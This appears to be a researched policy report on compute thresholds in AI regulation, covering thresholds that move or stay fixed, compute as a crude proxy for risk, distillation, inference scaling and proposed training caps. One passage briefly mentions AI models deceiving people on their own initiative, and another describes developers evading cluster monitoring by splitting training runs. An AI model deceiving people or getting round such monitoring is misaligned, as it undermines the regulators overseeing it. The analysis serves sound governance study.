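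Exempting the copies is reasonable if testers found the original harmless, but not if they found a dangerous ability, because that ability is then spreading to developers nobody is monitoring. A threshold that follows the frontier therefore works best while test results are reassuring. If tests find a dangerous ability, regulators need a way to stop the threshold from rising past models that have it. This is one reason Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to adjust even an automatic threshold.

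### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

The progress in algorithms that helps copies escape the threshold also gives regulators a reason to lower it. A run of 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models of a given ability has to keep lowering the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a formula could do this, reducing the threshold as new models do better on standard benchmarks for the same compute. They compare it to the way officials adjust sums of money in American laws for inflation.

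But Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms can also be an argument for raising the threshold, because a lower one brings in developers with less money. They call this a regulatory dilemma, citing work by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock.

The dilemma is easy to underestimate. Suppose the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. Compute grows fourfold a year. Algorithms improve threefold a year, which is within the range of 1.8 to 5.3 that Epoch AI gives for published estimates.

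| Years later | Largest run | Threshold at one tenth of the largest run | Fixed threshold | Threshold that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years the two moving thresholds differ by a factor of 144. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, and if chips by then give twice as much compute per dollar, a training run at the higher threshold would cost about $560 million and one at the lower about $4 million. A threshold set between them would do neither job well. For instance, a model trained at the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would use nine times the compute needed for the original ability, but only 1/160 of the compute used by the leading model.

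Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall, because the risk from a given ability also depends on attackers and defences. If society adapts, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. Regulators would have less room to relax the rules if attackers multiply or defences weaken.

They give even more weight to test results. The threshold should rise whenever a generation of models proves harmless, even if algorithms have not improved. This also fits the purpose of marking the frontier, since the frontier is the untested generation and the harmless one has by then been tested.

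The researchers wanted one number to do four jobs, but each choice about that number helps some and hurts others.

| Choice | Job it serves best | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Start above the frontier | Marking the most advanced models; sparing small developers | Catching dangers in existing models |
| Start at the frontier | Marking the most advanced models; checking companies' claims about current ones | Keeping the number of tests low |
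| Start below the frontier | Initial filter with a wide margin of safety | Sparing small developers |
| Keep the number fixed | Knowing before training whether the rule applies | Marking the most advanced models after a year or two |
| Follow the largest run | Marking the most advanced models; sparing small developers | Catching copies of a dangerous model |
| Fall as algorithms improve | Initial filter for a known dangerous ability | Sparing small developers |

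A regulator could use two compute thresholds. The first would follow the largest training run and determine which new models need testing. If the tests found a dangerous ability, the regulator would set the second at the amount of compute used to train that model, and lower it as algorithms improved. The second threshold might eventually apply to developers with only a few million dollars to spend, but by then the regulator would have evidence of a particular danger to justify the burden.

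## Why compute was called a crude proxy for risk

Even a scheme with two thresholds assumes that compute is some guide to danger, though the researchers who proposed thresholds never claimed it was a precise one. Heim and Koessler call it "only a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk through three correlations. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with the model's capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect for its own reasons.

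### From compute to risk

The link between compute and prediction error is the best established, because it is supported by scaling laws. These are roughly power laws, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same share of the remaining avoidable error. If that share were 30 per cent, an avoidable error of 100 units would fall to 70, then 49, then 34.

The curve assumes that a developer increases compute, parameters and data in proportion. Pistillo and colleagues point out that scaling laws also describe the best ratio between the three, so a developer that runs short of good data gets less from extra compute. They cite an estimate that language models will have used all public text written by people between 2026 and 2032 if datasets keep growing at the same rate. Synthetic data, private data, or images and video may delay this. The curve also compares models of one design. Two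 companies that use the same compute can end up with different errors because one has cleaned its data better or uses a better architecture.

The link between prediction error and capabilities is looser, because prediction error is an average that can hide sudden gains on particular tasks. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. All-or-nothing scoring may explain part of such a jump, but anyone extrapolating from the early scores would have predicted a model that could not do arithmetic. Researchers have also found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, performance improved again at a still larger scale.

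How much risk a model's capabilities create also depends on attackers and defences outside the model. If software companies are the first to use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and they repair what it finds, it may make everyone safer. If criminals use it first, and hospitals take a year to install updates, the same model with the same test scores does great harm.

Risk also depends on what people use a model for. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but people use it more widely and trust it with more important work, so greater capability can either lower or raise the risk of accidents. For example, a model that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and gives a million answers a day makes 1,000 mistakes a day. If its successor gets only one answer in 10,000 wrong but is so useful that it gives 100 million answers a day, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day. Heim and Koessler say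 that nobody has the data to tell whether the lower error rate or the greater reliance has the larger effect.

### How much the chain leaves

Some invented numbers show how quickly the connection weakens. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that one is no help in predicting the other along a straight line. Suppose that each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, which is strong. In a simple linear chain, where each quantity affects only the next and the disturbances at each link are unrelated, the correlations multiply:

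0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

Squaring this number gives 0.26, so compute would explain about a quarter of the variance in risk between models. The rest would come from data, algorithms, attackers, defences and uses.

Nobody has measured these correlations, so the table shows how the result changes with the assumed correlation. The last column also assumes that compute (on a logarithmic scale) and risk both follow bell curves.

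| Correlation at each link | Correlation between compute and risk | Share of variance explained | Chance that, of two random models, the one with more compute is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 53% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Suppose that developers release 1,000 models, each link has a correlation of 0.8, and a regulator tests the 100 models with the most compute. Those 100 would include about ten of the 20 riskiest models, compared with two in a random sample of 100. Developers can estimate compute before training, and the tests can then separate the ten from the other 90.

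In the same example, compute would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards. If the regulator restricted all 100 models because of their compute, 90 of the restrictions would fall on models outside the riskiest 20. The other ten of the riskiest 20 would face neither tests nor restrictions.

Compute is much better at separating models that are far apart than models that are close together. The 10,000-fold difference between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP outweighs most differences in data and method. But between models trained with 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, better data can easily make the one trained with less compute more capable. A regulator deciding how strictly to treat each of the leading models is comparing models this close, which strengthens the case against using compute to choose safeguards.

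### Hooker's case against thresholds

The fullest criticism of compute thresholds came from Sara Hooker, who is listed as an author on *Frontier AI Regulation*. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. She circulated drafts among people with a range of views on thresholds, and thanks Heim, Anderljung and Toner for comments.

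Hooker disagrees with the 2023 paper less than it appears. Anderljung and colleagues described focusing on very large amounts of compute as an "initial way" to find the most advanced models. They added that the scope should later account for other factors, since good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. Hooker mainly criticizes governments' subsequent decision to write fixed compute thresholds into rules.

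Her first argument is that the relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly. She lists small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, does better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. She also uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks open models by benchmark score. In two years, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent. More and more of the larger models scored below the best small one.

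She attributes this to three developments:

- Developers removed duplicates and poor material from their training data, so a model could learn as much from less.
- They found ways to improve a model with little or no extra training compute, such as training it to follow instructions, giving it tools or letting it look things up.
- New architectures changed how much performance a given amount of compute could buy, as the transformer did for language models, and she expects this to happen again.

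The leaderboard evidence has weaknesses. It sorts models by parameters, which are a poor guide to training compute, as the European Commission's examples of small models showed. Several of the comparisons also set a recent small model against an older large one, so they show that methods improved, not that extra compute had stopped helping developers who used the same methods. The leaderboard also ranked openly released models, almost all of them far below either official threshold. Transformer's piece accepts that smaller models sometimes win, but says the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

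Hooker's examples of successful small models include Cohere's own Command R and Aya 23. The company had a commercial reason to stress how good small models can be, though it would also have gained from rules that applied only to the largest models.

Her second argument, about prediction, is harder to answer. Justifying a particular threshold requires knowing which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws have proved reliable only for prediction error, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models because each data point is expensive. Some skills scale predictably, as code generation has across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others scale erratically. Governments also want forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where researchers' predictions are weakest. She finds no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number.

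Her third argument is that FLOP leaves out much of what makes a system dangerous. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has been trained to refuse harmful requests. A user can paste a whole book of sensitive biology into a model with a long context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) without changing its training compute. Many products combine several models, and a rule about single models may miss what the combination can do. A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. Each additional language requires more compute, so a threshold can penalise developers who try to serve many languages. A biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the American order's threshold for such models, 10^23 FLOP, by a factor of six without seeming much riskier than earlier models.

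Finally, Hooker objects that the thresholds led governments to prepare for future dangers and leave current models alone, since they covered almost no models released by July 2024. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more rare items from their training data, which can expose private information, but these harms appear in models far below either threshold. Governments have few technical staff, and she wants them to say which future risks justify assigning those staff to models that do not yet exist. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short version of the argument for policymakers, adds that a threshold gives developers a reason to manage their compute total instead of the risk.

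### What she would do instead

Hooker's main proposal is to replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically. She also wants governments to explain the risks they have in mind, commission technical reports before they choose a number, and settle how developers should count FLOP.

She argues that fixed thresholds work for quantities with stable, roughly bell-shaped distributions. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, because the distribution of birth weights will be much the same in ten years. Training compute is heavily skewed and changes every year, and governments often use relative measures for such quantities. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median, so the threshold rises as incomes rise.

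Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models released each year, ranked by an index of measures that could include compute, general performance and benchmarks for specific dangers such as help with biological weapons. They could rank general-purpose models separately from specialised ones.

Hooker's proposal would bring current models under scrutiny and dilute the faults of any one measure, but it has drawbacks she does not discuss. A percentile would guarantee that regulators examine a share of models each year, not a number of them, as she says. If developers report 1,000 models, regulators examine 50 to 100, and if they report 10,000, including many trivial ones, regulators examine 500 to 1,000. Somebody also has to collect the figures for every model in the ranking.

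The larger drawback is the loss of advance notice. A developer cannot know how its model ranks until competitors have released theirs, or how it scores on benchmarks until the model exists. Hooker's index might choose models for testing more accurately than compute does, but a company could not use it before training to determine whether its model needs protection against theft.

### Where the two sides disagree

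Heim and Koessler revised their paper the month after Hooker's essay appeared and addressed it briefly in the introduction. They grant that she raises relevant challenges but say she lacks nuance about the features of training compute, the function thresholds could have, and the regulations that already use them. They also cite her to support their own statement that compute is a very crude proxy.

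Part of the dispute disappears once the threshold is understood as a filter that selects models for testing. Hooker starts from the idea that policymakers "equate" compute with a model's propensity for harm. If they did, her example of two models with the same compute but different safety training would be decisive. Under a filter, both models would be tested, and the tests can show the difference. The EU's AI Act fits this reading fairly well, since it lets developers contest how their models are classified. Heim and Koessler would address harms such as biased hiring decisions or privacy breaches through rules that do not depend on compute.

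Hooker's claim about false negatives applies to a threshold used as a filter, which misses any danger below it. Defenders of thresholds usually reply that new dangers will appear in the largest models first. Her leaderboard evidence does not refute this, since a small model that beats an older large one is not the first to reach that level of capability. But her point about prediction weakens the reply, since nobody can be sure that the first dangerous model will be one of the largest.

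Anderljung and colleagues argue that because nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, regulators should look at every model that goes beyond what people have tested. Hooker agrees that nobody can predict this, but concludes that no compute threshold has a scientific basis and that governments should not build rules on one.

Which conclusion is better depends largely on what the rule requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates process rules, such as registration, where a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork, from substantive rules, such as a ban on some uses of a model, which need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change. Hooker's demand for scientific consensus is reasonable for a ban but excessive for a notification requirement. The EU's rules fall between the two because they require evaluations and risk-reduction measures as well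 as notification. Her criticism therefore applies more strongly to them than to the American order, which mainly required reports.

Neither side measures how much staff time thresholds divert from harms that people already suffer, which matters most to Hooker's argument about priorities. If a safety institute's 50 specialists spend most of their time on models above 10^26 operations, they have little left for those harms. Heim and Koessler show how a threshold saves work compared with testing every model, but that does not settle how a government should divide its staff between large new models and existing ones.

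### Better algorithms

Heim and Koessler accept that the connection between compute and risk may weaken or even disappear, but they predicted in 2024 that this would happen "over an extended period". They also thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model overtake several generations of models with more compute, partly because some of these improvements work best on large models.

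Algorithmic progress broadly fits the prediction of gradual change, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The difference is large enough to change what a regulator should do. Suppose testers first find a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the central estimate, a developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, after about 28 months. It would take 15 months at the fast end of the interval and nearly four years at the slow end. Pistillo and colleagues see some benefit in the delay because it gives people time to develop safety practices and defences before an ability spreads. A government that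 needs two years to build a defence would have enough time in the slow case but not in the fast one.

Algorithmic progress mainly weakens a compute threshold as an initial filter, because models with a known danger can be trained with less compute and fall below it. The threshold remains better at identifying the most advanced models, since the leading companies also use the better algorithms and usually combine them with more compute. A fixed threshold will also cover small developers before long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing more dangerous ones.

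### Smaller successors and distilled models

A second development breaks the assumption that each leading model uses more training compute than the last. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI got better returns from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another huge pre-training run. It expected training compute to rise again with later models. The comparison is an estimate because OpenAI has not published either figure.

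This makes compute thresholds worse at identifying the most advanced models. A rule that looked only for runs larger than any before would have missed GPT-5. A threshold well below the largest run would be much less likely to miss it, which supports Heim and Koessler's idea of setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run. Training compute can still be estimated in advance, but the estimate is a weaker sign of which model will turn out to be the best.

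In distillation, a small model learns directly from a large model's answers. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

Training a student model on a teacher's answers takes little additional compute. In a hypothetical case, a developer pre-trains an eight-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training it on 800,000 of the teacher's answers, averaging 5,000 tokens each, adds about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the original amount. The total is about a twentieth of the EU threshold, because the teacher's own training compute does not count.

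Distillation therefore undermines one of the six features that made compute attractive, that developers cannot reduce it without getting a weaker model. It does the most damage to the threshold's use as a filter for choosing which models to test, because a student may have some of its teacher's dangerous abilities without using enough compute to require a test. Regulators who have already examined the teacher know which abilities might spread, but they get no such warning if a developer outside their jurisdiction trained the teacher and released it openly. Distillation interferes less with using thresholds to identify the most advanced models, since a large teacher usually has to be trained first.

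### More computing after release

The most serious challenge to the thresholds is that they leave out inference compute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better on hard problems when they spend more computation on each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worked out what this could mean for thresholds.

He draws on research suggesting that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. From this he derives a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

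effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a user runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and uses 10,000 times the normal compute on a question. The extra inference has the same effect as increasing training compute by 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, orders of magnitude. The model then performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, but it performs like a model above both official thresholds. The range in the research would put the result anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

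That is the leap over several generations that Heim and Koessler thought unlikely. But the formula has limits. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help, and that someone who used 100,000 times the normal compute on a GPT-4-level model might waste most of it. Developers have been raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

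The gain also depends on the task. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where the work has many steps. This makes it more worrying for cyberattacks, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked, than for tasks with no clear test of success. Cost also limits who can use it. If a normal answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100, which is too expensive for a fraudster who wants a million messages but affordable for someone who needs one decisive answer.

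Training compute is a worse filter for risk once inference is considered, because the same model can be harmless with a little inference compute and dangerous with more. Knowing in advance whether a rule applies also becomes less useful, since a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but cannot know how much compute customers will later use on each question. However, the early duty to protect a model from theft may matter less, because, as Ord points out, a stolen model is less valuable if the thief has to pay heavily for every use.

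Ord also considers the possibility that developers will spend the extra inference on training better models. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its model suggested promising moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead before each move. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it played better without searching. Each repetition of these two steps made it stronger. Ord thinks a similar loop for general models could lead to explosive growth in capabilities. The compute spent on such a loop would largely count towards the EU threshold, but not under Heim and Koessler's rule of counting only pre-training.

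Events up to 2026 support neither a steady decline nor a sudden collapse. Ord's starting scenario, in which pre-training stays near GPT-4's level and only inference grows, has not fully come about, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 22 times GPT-4's training compute. But the change came faster than an "extended period" suggests. OpenAI announced o1 within weeks of Heim and Koessler's revision, and Ord was writing about the threat to thresholds within months. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari finds that abilities also come from "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it work through a task in a loop. He argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. The researchers who proposed thresholds had claimed only a correlation, and he too would keep thresholds for a first screening.

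Adding inference to the threshold would be complicated, because existing rules classify only the model, and the new rule would also have to classify what each customer did with it. The best compromise Ord can find is to cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also those above a lower number, such as 10^24, whose developers have trained them to make good use of extra inference. He admits that this is more complicated and gives fewer clear lines. It would also cover developers whom the original threshold was meant to exempt, because 10^24 operations cost only about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

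## Proposals that treat high compute as a danger in itself

Ord's lower threshold of 10^24 operations would bring some models under extra rules. Other writers have proposed the same number as a ceiling, above which nobody would be allowed to train a model. They too call compute a proxy and don't consider it harmful in itself, but under their schemes, crossing the threshold is reason enough to stop a run, whereas under a filter it only leads to closer examination.

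### Bans above a fixed amount

In March 2023, an open letter signed by AI researchers and business leaders asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The request would have been hard to turn into law, because a laboratory cannot tell in advance how powerful a system will be. A compute cap avoids that problem by forbidding training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute.

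Shortly before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) that governments ban training above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in one international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.) Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI. Above a lower "danger threshold", a company could train a model only after giving regulators positive evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. It might have to show, for instance, that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to show such things, so for now the rule between the two thresholds would work much like a ban.

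Miotti (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty forbids developing, possessing or using systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, it would have obliged governments to withdraw GPT-4, which was already in use and had taken about 20 times that much compute to train.

The most detailed plan comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP,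 a developer would hand over its code and data for review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse.

The plan would let people keep using existing models, 50 to 100 of which had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many can be freely downloaded, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The plan instead forbids training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

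| Proposal | Level in FLOP | Rule above it | Cost of the chips at Heim and Koessler's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, danger threshold | 10^21 | Developer must show that it follows safeguards | $700 |
| Scher and colleagues, Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Inspectors approve and monitor the run | $7,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, limit for older models | 10^23 | Ban on further training | $70,000 |
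| Miotti, moratorium threshold | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use | $700,000 |
| Scher and colleagues, Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Ban on training | $700,000 |

These levels are too low to serve the aim of sparing small developers. A student could exceed Miotti's danger threshold on a modest budget, and a start-up could easily afford to exceed the limit in either ban.

Miotti's reasons for choosing 10^24 are fairly loose. *Taking control* describes this threshold as about the size of ChatGPT, cites GPT-4's high scores in professional exams and forecasts of AGI within a few years, and notes that most AI development needs far less compute. These points support paying attention to the leading models, but they do not show that danger begins near 10^24.

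Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. They set their threshold below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The threshold is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. A run could therefore pass it without producing a dangerous model.

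The MIRI draft's legal text is harsher than that reasoning. Anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the definition gives a developer no way to rebut this presumption of intent. The EU's AI Act also contains a presumption, but it concerns what a model can do, and the developer may contest it.

An outline that has circulated online comes closer to using compute as a filter. Inspectors would have to monitor any training run above its "Frontier" threshold as it happened, and could pause it if the model seemed too dangerous for the precautions in place. Training above its "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden unless a supermajority of an expert board accepted the safety case and every government in the scheme agreed. Both thresholds would rise a little each day on a published schedule, so that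 the end of a pause would not set off a sudden jump. The board could quickly lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. The compute count would also include the compute used to train any model that wrote part of the training data, which would close the gap that distillation leaves in the EU rules.

### Why the limit would come before the test

The best argument for a cap is that a dangerous model already exists by the time it fails a test, and a thief may have copied it. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which would take more invasive monitoring. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but before training nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do, and a regulator can already measure compute.

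Anderljung and colleagues also started from the unpredictability of new models, and concluded that governments should examine each new generation closely. Miotti expects little from such examination, because testers would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has, and no known safeguard would reliably remove a dangerous ability if they found one. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) relies more on training compute itself. It describes compute as a "sufficiently reliable predictor" of the performance and risks of most existing language models, and finds no better way to evaluate existential risk. That is a much stronger claim than the crude correlation that Heim and Koessler defend, and the weak links between compute and risk are evidence against it.

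This dispute depends more on the size of the feared harm than on how accurately compute indicates danger. If one generation of models in 50 includes a model that could cause a catastrophe, and tests catch such a model 80 per cent of the time, then relying on tests would let one through in one generation out of 250. Those odds may be tolerable if the catastrophe is a wave of fraud, but Scher and colleagues fear human extinction, for which almost any avoidable chance looks too high.

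### Objections to a cap

Heim and Koessler want models evaluated during training as well as afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could require regular evaluations for a training run to continue, and halt the run if the model passed a capability threshold. Testing during training would answer much of the timing argument if tests could detect a dangerous ability while it was still weak. The same chips could instead enforce a cap by proving that nobody had used them to train a model above a set size.

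The timing argument also applies to an untested model of any size, so it cannot by itself justify 10^24. The proposers have to add that smaller models have turned out to be harmless. But by 2025 people had experience with much larger models, including xAI's Grok-3, released that year, which Epoch AI estimates used 460 times as much compute as the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues can reply that a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce better models as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, such a run would match Grok-3 after about five and a half years. The limit therefore has a large margin, and whether that is its main strength or its main drawback depends on how much one fears overshooting.

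A ban also stops people from producing the evidence that might justify lifting it. Regulators using a threshold as a filter raise it when a generation of large models proves harmless, but a ban prevents anyone from building those models. Miotti would let the international consortium do research above the limit, and would lift the moratorium if the consortium found compelling evidence that people can build and use such systems safely. Scher and colleagues would look mainly for progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They want to see years of solved problems and an established consensus that the methods work, which could take decades. In the meantime, the coalition could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology.

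A cap conflicts with Heim and Koessler's rule that a crude metric should trigger only light duties, since a ban is the heaviest duty. They make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced companies, but a limit that costs $700,000 to reach is too low to qualify.

A cap is also harder to enforce than a filter. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold can restrain advanced AI only if training a dangerous model requires large clusters that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold stay harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a run over many small clusters, each of which the rules permit. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though a skilled adversary might evade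 such searches.

Better algorithms threaten the second condition. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so it would be impractical to break the ban in secret on a smaller cluster. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that governments need to monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year. After two years it would have fewer than two chips, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous.

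For this reason they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Ord's finding about inference adds another problem, because a user could get much better results from a permitted model by running it with far more compute. A single illegal success could defeat the purpose of a cap, whereas a filter that misses a dangerous model still provides information about the others.

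Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, since inspectors would monitor training runs and governments would track researchers. They think an unrestricted race carries more risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

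*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concentrates on building a "Compute Pause Button", its term for the means to stop large training runs. Governments could control chip supply, require licences, or use hardware that lets only authorised people operate very large clusters. A government could build these means without committing to a particular limit, but someone would still have to decide when to use them.

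### A limit on the size of each step

A compute threshold that starts as a filter could gradually become a prohibition. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes how a duty to notify the government might grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually into a need for approval, as with rocket launches and some biological experiments. A company could then train above the threshold only if it first persuaded the regulator.

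Anderljung and colleagues suggest a rule between a filter and a ban. Their standard against large jumps in capability could define a large jump as some multiple of the compute used for the biggest model "known to be safe", adjusted for better algorithms, but they do not choose the multiple.

Suppose the multiple is three and the largest model known to be safe took 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithms have since become 1.5 times as efficient, the next model may use up to 2 × 10^26. Its developer may not exceed that limit, even if it agrees to have the model tested. Once testers find the new model safe, the limit rises. The limit is meant to keep each model only slightly beyond the last, so that dangerous abilities will probably be weaker when they first appear.

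This limit would have slowed the industry considerably. Grok-3 took 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, so even without the adjustment for algorithms, developers would have had to build and clear at least two models of intermediate size first. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, developers could keep up that pace only if they established that a larger model was safe about every five months. If each model took a year to clear, better algorithms would use up the whole allowance and training runs could not grow.

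The rule avoids the main logical problem with a fixed cap, because developers keep producing the evidence that moves the limit. Unlike with a threshold that follows the largest run, a reckless competitor cannot raise the limit by training a huge model. But the rule depends on somebody declaring a model "known to be safe". A cautious regulator might never do so, and the limit would then become a fixed cap.

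### The biology threshold

The executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models only required developers to make the same reports as those above the general threshold of 10^26. But the order set the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower, so the type of data itself counted as evidence of danger.

The reasoning is plausible, because a model trained on virus sequences might help someone design a more dangerous virus, even if training it took far less compute than training a chatbot. Heim doubted that a compute threshold could pick out such models, partly because a developer could escape the rule by adding other data. Developers had also already passed the threshold, so it was less useful as a warning of something new.

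These mistakes do fairly little harm if developers only have to report their training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions a stricter version, in which chips would automatically block the training of particularly risky types of model above some low limit. Heim's objections would matter much more under that version, because a wrong classification would stop a research project, not just require a report.

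### Compute as evidence in court

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies applying existing law could treat training compute as one sign of how risky a system is, along with its capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. This would not require a threshold.

Tort law lets people sue for harm that others cause them. Under it, a developer may owe a duty of reasonable care, which can depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Pistillo and colleagues think companies' public promises about security and testing might create such a duty, and compute might help determine how much security was necessary. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and skips tests for hacking ability, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could argue that anyone training a model with that much compute should have expected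 it to be good at hacking.

Training compute can help show whether a developer could have foreseen harm. After an accident, experts can test the model's abilities directly, but foreseeability depends on what the developer could have known beforehand, and compute is one of the few facts available then. However, a company that used little compute to distill a larger model into a capable smaller one might cite the low figure to argue that nobody could have expected harm, even though it knew what the larger model could do.

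Such cases may be rare. Pistillo and colleagues cite research showing that courts seldom hold anyone liable for faulty software, often because nobody was physically injured. Agencies may have more opportunities to consider training compute. They could treat a large increase as a sign that a regulated product has changed, for example when a manufacturer replaces the model inside a medical device. They could also consider compute when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule or assess a threat to national security.

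### What crossing each line means

| Use | What crossing the line is taken to show | What follows | Whether later evidence can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial filter, Heim and Koessler | The model might be dangerous | Notification, tests and temporary precautions | Yes, reassuring tests end the special duties |
| Biology threshold, executive order | A biological model might be dangerous | Reports on plans, security and test results | Not the reporting duty, which depends on compute and data type |
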